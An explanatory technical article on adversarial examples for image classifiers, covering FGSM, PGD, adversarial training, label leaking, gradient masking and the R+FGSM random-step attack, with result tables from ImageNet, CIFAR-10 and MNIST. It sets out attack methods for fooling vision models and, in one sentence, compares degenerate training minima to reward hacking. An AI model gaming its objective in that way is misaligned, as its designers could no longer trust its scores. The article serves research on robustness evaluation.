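# Two-step attacks on adversarially trained networks and the overestimation of robustness

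## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person would see no difference.

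The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label those correctly too. Such networks can score very well against the attack used in training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that some of those scores were misleading, because many of the errors returned when they added a small random step before the usual attack.

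### Why small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker can raise the sum by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 3,072. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum moves by about $96m$, as much as if the attacker had moved 96 values with average-sized weights through their whole range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights are equally large, it typically moves the sum by less than $2m$.

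Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Attacks that assume linearity fool these networks.

Random testing is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one.

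### What the attacker may do

Measuring resistance to "slight" changes requires a definition of slight. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model under attack. It also specifies the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware author, for instance, gains only if the detector classifies a malicious file as harmless.

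For images, researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in the ℓ∞ norm. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

No single colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, but all of them may change at once. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore means eight levels, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Tramèr and colleagues used 16/256, or about sixteen levels, which lets the same value range from 104 to 136. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had also used a maximum of sixteen, because they judged that people perceive such changes as a little noise, if at all.

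Budgets for large photographs have shrunk since the ImageNet experiments of 2017. *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes its models from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2017 experiments allowed changes about four times as large as this ImageNet budget. A budget of 0.5 or more makes the test meaningless, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey and no classifier can do better than guess.

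The attacker's knowledge is the remaining part of the threat model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker has only partial knowledge. Definitions of "black-box" vary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for an attacker who can observe only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

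Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a property called transfer, so a black-box attacker can target a model without seeing inside it. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the real target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured how often this works on ImageNet with a budget of sixteen levels. They trained two copies of a classifier called Inception v3 from different random starts. Of the one-step adversarial images that fooled one copy, 56% also fooled the other. For a much more thorough multi-step attack, the share was only 13%, even though that attack fooled its original target more than 99% of the time.

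### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that the images come from. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. For each image, the formula takes the largest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can produce. It then averages these losses over all images and selects the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

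If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough maximum loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed change could make the network misclassify it. They cannot do so because the loss is not a concave function of $\delta$. It may have many separate peaks, and climbing one does not reveal whether another is higher. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. With a budget of eight whole levels in each direction, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible images can have about 3,780 digits.

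Developers therefore use an attack to approximate the maximum. At each training step, they run the attack against the current network and update the parameters on the resulting images. The mix of clean and adversarial images varies. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two equal weight in the loss, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial ones, and Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images.

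Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, gives this procedure some support. It implies that if the attack has found the true inner maximum, an update that lowers the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. But the theorem requires an exact maximum and a smoothness that common networks lack, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments in which the training loss fell steadily. This evidence is ambiguous, because the training loss also falls when the network's gradients no longer lead the attack to damaging perturbations that remain nearby, an effect known as gradient masking.

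### Three attacks and what they cost

The cheapest approximation pretends that the loss is linear around the image. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then the loss at $x+\delta$ is roughly the loss at $x$ plus the sum of $g_i \delta_i$, and the attacker can maximise each term separately by moving that coordinate the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The result is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

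$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear model such as logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, the attack's success depends on how well the linear approximation holds over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

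Unlike earlier attacks, FGSM was fast enough to run inside a training loop. Training with FGSM reduced a handwritten-digit network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. The network had learned to handle FGSM, but these tests did not measure how it would perform against stronger attacks.

A variant called Step-LL aims at the label that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$, and moves the image towards it:

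$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The minus sign appears because the attacker now wants a small loss for the wrong label. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so an attack that only lowers confidence in the correct label often changes the prediction from one breed to another, whereas targeting the least likely label forces a more serious error. Step-LL also doesn't use the correct label, so a network in training cannot learn to read that label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues chose Step-LL for their ImageNet models.

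Projected gradient descent, or PGD, gives up the single large step for many small ones. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to its nearest edge. Because PGD computes a fresh gradient after every step, it can follow a loss surface that bends. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images at budgets from 2 to 32 levels, while repeated small steps towards the least likely label succeeded on more than 99%.

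The computation an attack needs can be counted in gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM and Step-LL need one gradient per image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of two levels each. Since every training step also needs a gradient for the parameters, FGSM training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and seven-step PGD training about eight times as much. Testing can also take a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes, and for lack of computing power it uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images in its evaluation.

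To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. It reached many different local maxima with nearly the same values, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher ones. This is encouraging for the networks they examined, but the sample was small, and they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

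### Robust accuracy and its one-sided error

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly. An altered image that lies within the budget and fools the network proves that the network is vulnerable there, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, whichever attack is used. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which methods for certified robustness aim to provide.

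In the results of Mądry and colleagues, the bound falls as the search becomes more thorough. Each half of the table describes one fixed network, trained with PGD, at one fixed budget. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Test set and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
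| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues point to a larger overstatement in earlier work, which tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. At that budget the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the figure cannot have been right.

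Different attacks also fail on different images, so an image should count towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under every attack tried. Suppose a network correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack. Attack A makes it mislabel 300 of the 900, leaving 600, or a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B makes it mislabel 500, leaving 400, or 40%. If both attacks succeed on only 250 of the same images, then A succeeds on 50 that B misses, and the two together succeed on 300 + 500 − 250 = 550. That leaves 350 images, or 35%, which is lower than the 40% measured with B alone. The true figure may be lower still, since an untried attack may succeed on some of the 350.

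Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example count, which they write as $\mathrm{mean}_{x} \min_{a} f(a(x))$. Here $f$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the formula takes the worst attack $a$ for each image $x$ and then averages over the images. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure. The reported figure also depends on the denominator. Under attack A, the network still labels 60% of all images correctly, or 67% of those it labelled correctly before the attack. Kurakin and colleagues used the second kind of ratio when they compared models of different sizes.

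A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation budget used to measure it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for ten-step PGD training, measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

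Even with the budget stated, the value of a robust accuracy figure depends on whether the attack came close to the inner maximum and whether the threat model covers the perturbations that matter. If the attack did not come close, a better search within the same budget will lower the figure. A rotated photograph can lie far outside an ℓ∞ budget of eight levels and still show the same object, so robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to a less restricted attacker. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited but defend their use, because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against such an attacker.

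## How single-step adversarial training hides its gradients

Before 2016, researchers had tested adversarial training only on small images such as handwritten digits. Kurakin and colleagues extended it to ImageNet by training an Inception v3 classifier on examples from Step-LL, an attack that takes one gradient step towards the least likely label. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, an ordinary Inception v3 labelled 29.5% of images correctly. The adversarially trained network labelled 73.9% correctly, not far below its 77.6% on clean images.

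The training gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. When the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely label, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure, but concluded that the network had "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks" because multi-step examples seldom fooled a second model. A black-box attacker would therefore have to rely on single-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist.

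That inference makes two assumptions that their experiments did not test. The first is that a network that resists single-step examples computed on itself will also resist those computed on another model. The second is that multi-step examples transfer poorly to adversarially trained networks, although Kurakin and colleagues had measured transfer only between normally trained networks.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer between 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks, some of them trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues. The table gives each target network's accuracy on examples that the attacker made on a separate network with a different random initialization, at a budget of sixteen levels.

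| Attack | Examples made on | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ordinary network | 16.2% | 66.7% |
| FGSM | adversarially trained network | 31.6% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step | ordinary network | 2.7% | 55.8% |
| Multi-step | adversarially trained network | 60.1% | 28.5% |

Multi-step examples transfer well if the attacker's network had the same kind of training as the target. They cut the trained target's accuracy to 28.5%, so on CIFAR-10 the assumption about multi-step examples fails for an attacker who knows or guesses the training method. In the FGSM rows, which bear on the other assumption, examples from the ordinary network did more damage than examples from the trained one against either target.

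### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found one way a network can do well against its training attack without becoming robust. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy rose from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on images perturbed by eight levels, whereas a working attack should lower accuracy.

They called the effect label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Because the perturbation is also simple and predictable, the network can learn to recognise it. For example, a network that mistakes a clean picture of a husky for a malamute may classify the perturbed picture correctly, because the attack has added a pattern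 that the network has learned to associate with "husky".

The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label, such as Step-LL. A network trained and tested with Step-LL scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014, and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that. Kurakin and colleagues advised evaluators to give FGSM the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

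Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, describe label leaking as a shortcut in which the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. Step-LL removes this shortcut by withholding the true label. However, Tramèr and colleagues examined the ImageNet network and found that the attack was still not a good approximation to the worst case.

### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the predicted label, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker can still build a smooth substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and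 use them on the original classifier.

A random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees, has no gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with 100 trees that labelled 97.1% of clean MNIST digits correctly, yet FGSM examples made on a neural network transferred to it at a rate of 99%. Masking a model's gradient hides which changes to the input would fool it, but the model still makes the same mistakes. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises that transferred examples can evade any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the underlying wrong predictions.

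Gradients can exist and still be useless because they are too small or too noisy, or because they point in the wrong direction. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts all of these as masking, whether or not the defender intended it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish masking that a network learns during training from masking that a designer builds in. Single-step adversarial training produces the learned kind. Masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring its extent.

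### Two ways to reach a low training loss

The reason a network might learn to mask its gradients lies in the training objective. Single-step training replaces the worst-case perturbation in the min-max formula with the output of one gradient step:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x_\theta^{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y)\big].$$

Here $x_\theta^{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is the image that FGSM produces from $x$. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for a sufficiently flexible family of networks, this objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. At a robust minimum $\theta^*$, no allowed change produces a high loss:

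$$L(\theta^*, x_{\theta^*}^{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

At what they call a degenerate minimum, damaging changes exist and the attack misses them:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\theta^*}^{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y).$$

The left-hand side can be close to zero in both cases. The objective contains only that side, so it does not favor the robust network.

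A one-dimensional example shows how a small change to the loss can mislead a single-step attack. Suppose the loss is $1.2 - \delta$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The slope at zero is −1, so a single step goes to $\delta = -1$, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2.2. Adding a ripple, $0.27\sin(10\delta)$, changes the loss by at most 0.27 at any point, but it makes the slope at zero +1.7. The single step now goes to $\delta = 1$, so the training loss is only 0.05, even though the worst-case loss, still at $\delta = -1$, has risen to about 2.35.

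Training can reach a degenerate minimum because the parameters $\theta$ appear in the objective twice. They determine how the network classifies the perturbed image and, through the gradient, which perturbed image the attack produces. Each update treats the current adversarial images as fixed data but also changes the gradients used to generate the next ones. Once those gradients lead to images that are easy to classify, the adversarial part of the loss is small and does little to move the network out of the minimum. A multi-step attack is less likely to produce such easy images because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

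Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on the trained network are easy even for undefended networks to classify correctly, so the training had weakened the attack itself. Overfitting alone, in which the network resists the perturbations it saw but remains open to others, would not explain this. Attacking an overfitted network would still produce harmful perturbations, which should fool networks that had never trained on them. Tramèr and colleagues compare the effect to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores highly on its formal objective by means that its designers did not want.

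### Measurements on Inception v3

To find out which kind of minimum training had reached, Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 with the adversarially trained one from Kurakin and colleagues. They first divided the loss that Step-LL produced by the loss that a strong multi-step attack produced, so a perfect single-step attack would score 100%. The average was 19% on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. A lower figure means a worse attack, because the paper's appendix defines the measure as a ratio of losses, but the main text confusingly describes the attack as getting "within" these percentages of the optimum. The true ratios may be lower, since a strong multi-step attack may also fall short of the maximum loss.

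The single-step and multi-step perturbations also pointed in less similar directions on the trained network. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations that point the same way and 0 for perturbations at right angles, was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. If both attacks had moved every colour value by the full budget, they would have moved about 56% of the values in the same direction on the ordinary network and 51% on the trained one, compared with 50% by chance.

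A flatter loss alone cannot explain why the attack failed, because adversarial training made the gradients larger. Their average length was 0.10 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.17 on the trained one. Some earlier defences had worked by flattening the loss until the gradients were too small to use, including defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Wang and Zhang found that gradients shrank in a CIFAR-10 network trained with seven-step PGD, where the average squared gradient length was 3.8, compared with 395 for an undefended network. The numbers from the two studies are not comparable because the datasets and scales differ.

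Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with several network designs, using FGSM with a budget of 0.3 and the predicted label instead of the true one. The table lists the loss ratios alongside the trained networks' error rates. "Transferred" is the highest error rate caused by FGSM examples from any of the other models.

| Network design | Loss ratio, ordinary | Loss ratio, trained | Error, own FGSM | Error, transferred FGSM |
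|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 32.1% |

The ratio fell in every design, but masking was more severe in some than in others. Where the ratio fell to 1% or less, transferred examples caused at least four times as many errors as examples made using the network itself. In design D, which learned a nearly linear function, the ratio stayed higher and the two error rates were much closer. Design B was the only network on which the direct attack did better than the transferred ones. It was trained with input dropout, which randomly removes part of each image, and Tramèr and colleagues think this made the training examples more varied. Five networks are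 too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the poor linear approximation causing the misleading scores.

### When the weaker attacker does better

On ImageNet, masking left the adversarially trained Inception v3 more vulnerable to a black-box transfer attack than to a direct one. Its top-1 error, the share of images for which its highest-ranked label was wrong, was 22.0% on clean images. The error rose to 26.6% on Step-LL examples made on the network itself and to 36.3% on examples made on Inception v4, a different network with no adversarial training. The direct attack therefore added fewer than five percentage points of error, while the transferred attack added about fourteen.

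The first version of the paper gives the error rates for every pairing of three models. Its figures for the two attacks just described are 0.2 points higher.

| Examples made on | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.7% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| Trained Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.5% | 60.2% |

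A white-box attacker can also make examples on Inception v4, so the best white-box attack must be at least as damaging as any transferred one. If a transferred attack does more damage than the white-box attack that was tested, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples within its budget, probably because the target's gradients were misleading. Here the direct Step-LL attack gives an upper bound of 73.4% on robust accuracy, but the transferred examples lower that bound to 63.7%. A network that resists transferred examples better than a direct attack may still be masking its gradients, because transferred examples may also miss most of its weaknesses.

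Adversarial training had helped somewhat, since Inception v4's examples fooled the ordinary Inception v3 more often than the adversarially trained one, at 43.8%. But the trained network's score against its own Step-LL examples did not show that it was safe from a black-box attacker, who could fool it more often with the same single-step method and no access to the network.

The table's middle row is the evidence against simple overfitting. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary Inception v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for examples made on Inception v4. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. Neither target was adversarially trained, so neither could have learned to resist these perturbations. The FGSM results of Na and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show the same weakness.

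Papernot and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier, when they trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. Adversarial examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.1% of the time, while those computed on a substitute network fooled it 38.5% of the time. When they trained at 0.3 as well, both rates were close to 1%, so the weakness seemed to come from attacking with larger changes than the network had trained on. Tramèr and colleagues found the same gap with attacks that stayed within the training budget.

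### The loss near a training image

A gradient can be large and still mislead. Tramèr and colleagues plotted a trained MNIST network's loss as they moved images in two directions, the sign of its own gradient and the sign of another network's gradient. Very close to the image, the loss rose steeply in the first direction. Farther out, it hardly changed in that direction, while moving in the second direction led to a misclassification. They had picked images on which the transferred attack succeeded, so the plots illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how common it is.

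The perturbations often traced the shape of the digit and only made it fainter. When the researchers raised the budget to 1, so that the signed gradient replaced the image, the network still labelled 43% of the results correctly. It could often recognise the digit from the attack alone, much as in label leaking, even though the researchers had computed the training attack from predicted labels.

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked how a CIFAR-10 network changed during FGSM training. After 4,000 training steps, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at a perturbation budget of eight pixel levels. The network's outputs on FGSM and multi-step examples began to diverge after about 8,000 steps, and after 60,000 steps PGD raised the loss far more than FGSM did. In a network trained with PGD, the two attacks had similar effects throughout.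 Later researchers found that the change can also happen abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

Vivek and Babu also found that a larger FGSM step did not always produce a larger loss in the FGSM-trained network. A better attack could not behave like this, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The original ImageNet results show a slight version of the same anomaly, with the trained network's accuracy against Step-LL rising from 73.5% at two levels to 74.5% at eight. That alone is weak evidence of masking, because a single step also overshoots on undefended networks. The ordinary network's accuracy rose slightly too, from 27.2% at eight levels to 29.5% at sixteen. After adversarial training, the gradient is distorted mainly near the original image, so an attacker who first moves a short distance away, even at random, can find a more useful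 gradient there.

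## The two-step attack, a random step followed by a gradient step

Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that shifts the image slightly at random before computing the gradient. They called it R+FGSM and defined it as

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big),$$

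where $\alpha$ is the size of the random step and lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$.

### How the two moves share the budget

In the random step, the attacker draws a number for each colour value from a bell curve centred on zero and keeps only its sign, so each value is equally likely to rise or fall by $\alpha$. The attacker then computes the gradient at the shifted image $x'$ and moves every value by the remaining $\varepsilon - \alpha$. Together, the two steps change each value by at most $\alpha + (\varepsilon - \alpha) = \varepsilon$, so the result stays within the ℓ∞ budget. Clipping values to the valid colour range only brings them closer to the original.

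Published versions of the formula differ in the size of the gradient step. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a gradient step of the full $\varepsilon$ after a random step of $\varepsilon/2$. Taken literally, that attack can change a value by $1.5\varepsilon$, or 24 levels when the budget is 16, so robust accuracy measured with it would be too low for the stated budget. *What's in the box?!* (2021) gives a gradient step of $\varepsilon - \alpha$, as Tramèr and colleagues do.

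When the random step and the gradient step move a colour value in the same direction, it changes by the full $\varepsilon$. When they move it in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the value ends up $|2\alpha - \varepsilon|$ from where it began. Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ on ImageNet, so opposite steps cancel exactly and leave the value unchanged. If the random directions are unrelated to the gradient, this happens to about half of the values.

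This has a price, which is easy to work out for a linear loss. Write $g$ for its gradient and $s_i$ for the random signs. The loss rises by

$$\alpha \sum_i s_i g_i + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \sum_i |g_i| .$$

The random sum averages to zero, so on a linear model the random step wastes its share of the budget, and with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ the expected increase is half of what FGSM achieves. The random step can help only if the loss is curved enough that the gradient at $x'$ gives a better attack direction than the gradient at $x$.

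Adding the same random step before Step-LL, which moves towards the least likely label, gives R+Step-LL. The gradient step becomes $-(\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL}))$.

### Two moves and one gradient

The name "two-step attack" refers to the two moves R+FGSM makes, a random step and then a gradient step. Kurakin and colleagues define a one-step method as one that computes a single gradient. R+FGSM fits that definition, and Tramèr and colleagues also call it a single-step attack. An attack with two gradient steps computes a gradient at the original image, moves, computes another gradient at the new position and moves again.

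| Attack | Where it starts | Gradients | Size of each gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the original image | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |
| R+FGSM | every value shifted by exactly $\alpha$, up or down | 1 | $\varepsilon - \alpha$ |
| Two gradient steps | the original image | 2 | typically $\varepsilon/2$ |
| PGD with a random start | a random point anywhere within the budget | one per step | chosen by the attacker, followed by projection |

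R+FGSM therefore costs almost exactly as much as FGSM, since drawing random signs takes far less computation than a pass through the network.

### An example with one coordinate

Take an image with a single colour value, a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ and a random step of $\alpha = 4$. Suppose that the loss depends on the change $\delta$ as follows:

$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} 0.1 + 0.3(-\delta - 1) & \text{if } \delta < -1, \\ 0.2 + 0.1\,\delta & \text{if } -1 \le \delta \le 1, \\ 0.3 + 0.01(\delta - 1) & \text{if } \delta > 1. \end{cases}$$

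The loss rises with $\delta$ near the original value, almost levels off beyond $\delta = 1$, and climbs steeply as $\delta$ decreases below $-1$. The worst allowed change is $\delta = -8$, where the loss is 2.2.

The slope at zero is +0.1, so FGSM moves to +8, where the loss is only 0.37. Two gradient steps of 4 end at the same point, because the slope at +4 is still slightly positive. Smaller steps wouldn't help either, because any sequence of gradient steps from the original value starts to the right and never reaches a negative slope that would turn it back.

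R+FGSM first steps to +4 or −4 with equal probability. From +4, the gradient step again ends at +8. At −4, the slope is −0.3, so the gradient step goes left and reaches −8, the worst case. A single attempt finds it half the time, and $k$ independent attempts find it at least once with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$. Five attempts succeed 97% of the time and require five gradient computations.

The random step has to be long enough. With $\alpha = 0.5$, both outcomes of the coin flip lie in the middle region, where the loss still increases to the right, so the attack fails every time. PGD with a random start can also avoid this failure. If it draws its starting point uniformly from −8 to 8, it starts to the left of −1 with probability 7/16 and then moves left to −8 as the loss increases.

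With one coordinate, the random step has an even chance of guessing the damaging direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and random signs match any particular direction on about 1,536 of them, with a standard deviation of about 28, so they almost never match on even 60%. The random step therefore cannot do the damage itself in a real image. Kurakin and colleagues note that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. However, the random step can move the image to a point where the next gradient is more informative.

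The formula for repeated attempts doesn't carry over to real images either. If each attempt on image $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$. This probability stays at zero, however large $k$ is, for an image whose gradient points the attack in the wrong direction from every random starting point.

### The ImageNet test

Tramèr and colleagues compared Step-LL, R+Step-LL and an attack with two gradient steps towards the least likely label. They used 10,000 test images, a budget of 16/256 and $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. Besides the Inception networks, they attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of Inception ResNet v2, a related design with shortcut connections between layers. The table gives top-1 error rates.

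| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4, ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, and the attack still needed only one gradient per image. Examples transferred from Inception v4 had lowered the bound only to 63.7%.

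The random step also strengthened the attack on all three ordinary networks, by 6 to 10 points. A random step would weaken the attack if the loss were linear, so Tramèr and colleagues infer that loss functions are generally less smooth near the data.

R+Step-LL adds a random step, but it also halves the gradient step from sixteen levels to eight. The shorter step could itself raise the error, because a long single step can overshoot. The Step-LL results of Kurakin and colleagues at different budgets allow a rough check. Halving the step did no extra damage to the adversarially trained network and added only about two points of error on the ordinary Inception v3. The random step must therefore cause nearly all of the jump in error on the adversarially trained network and most of the smaller jump on the ordinary one.

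### Why a random direction beat the gradient

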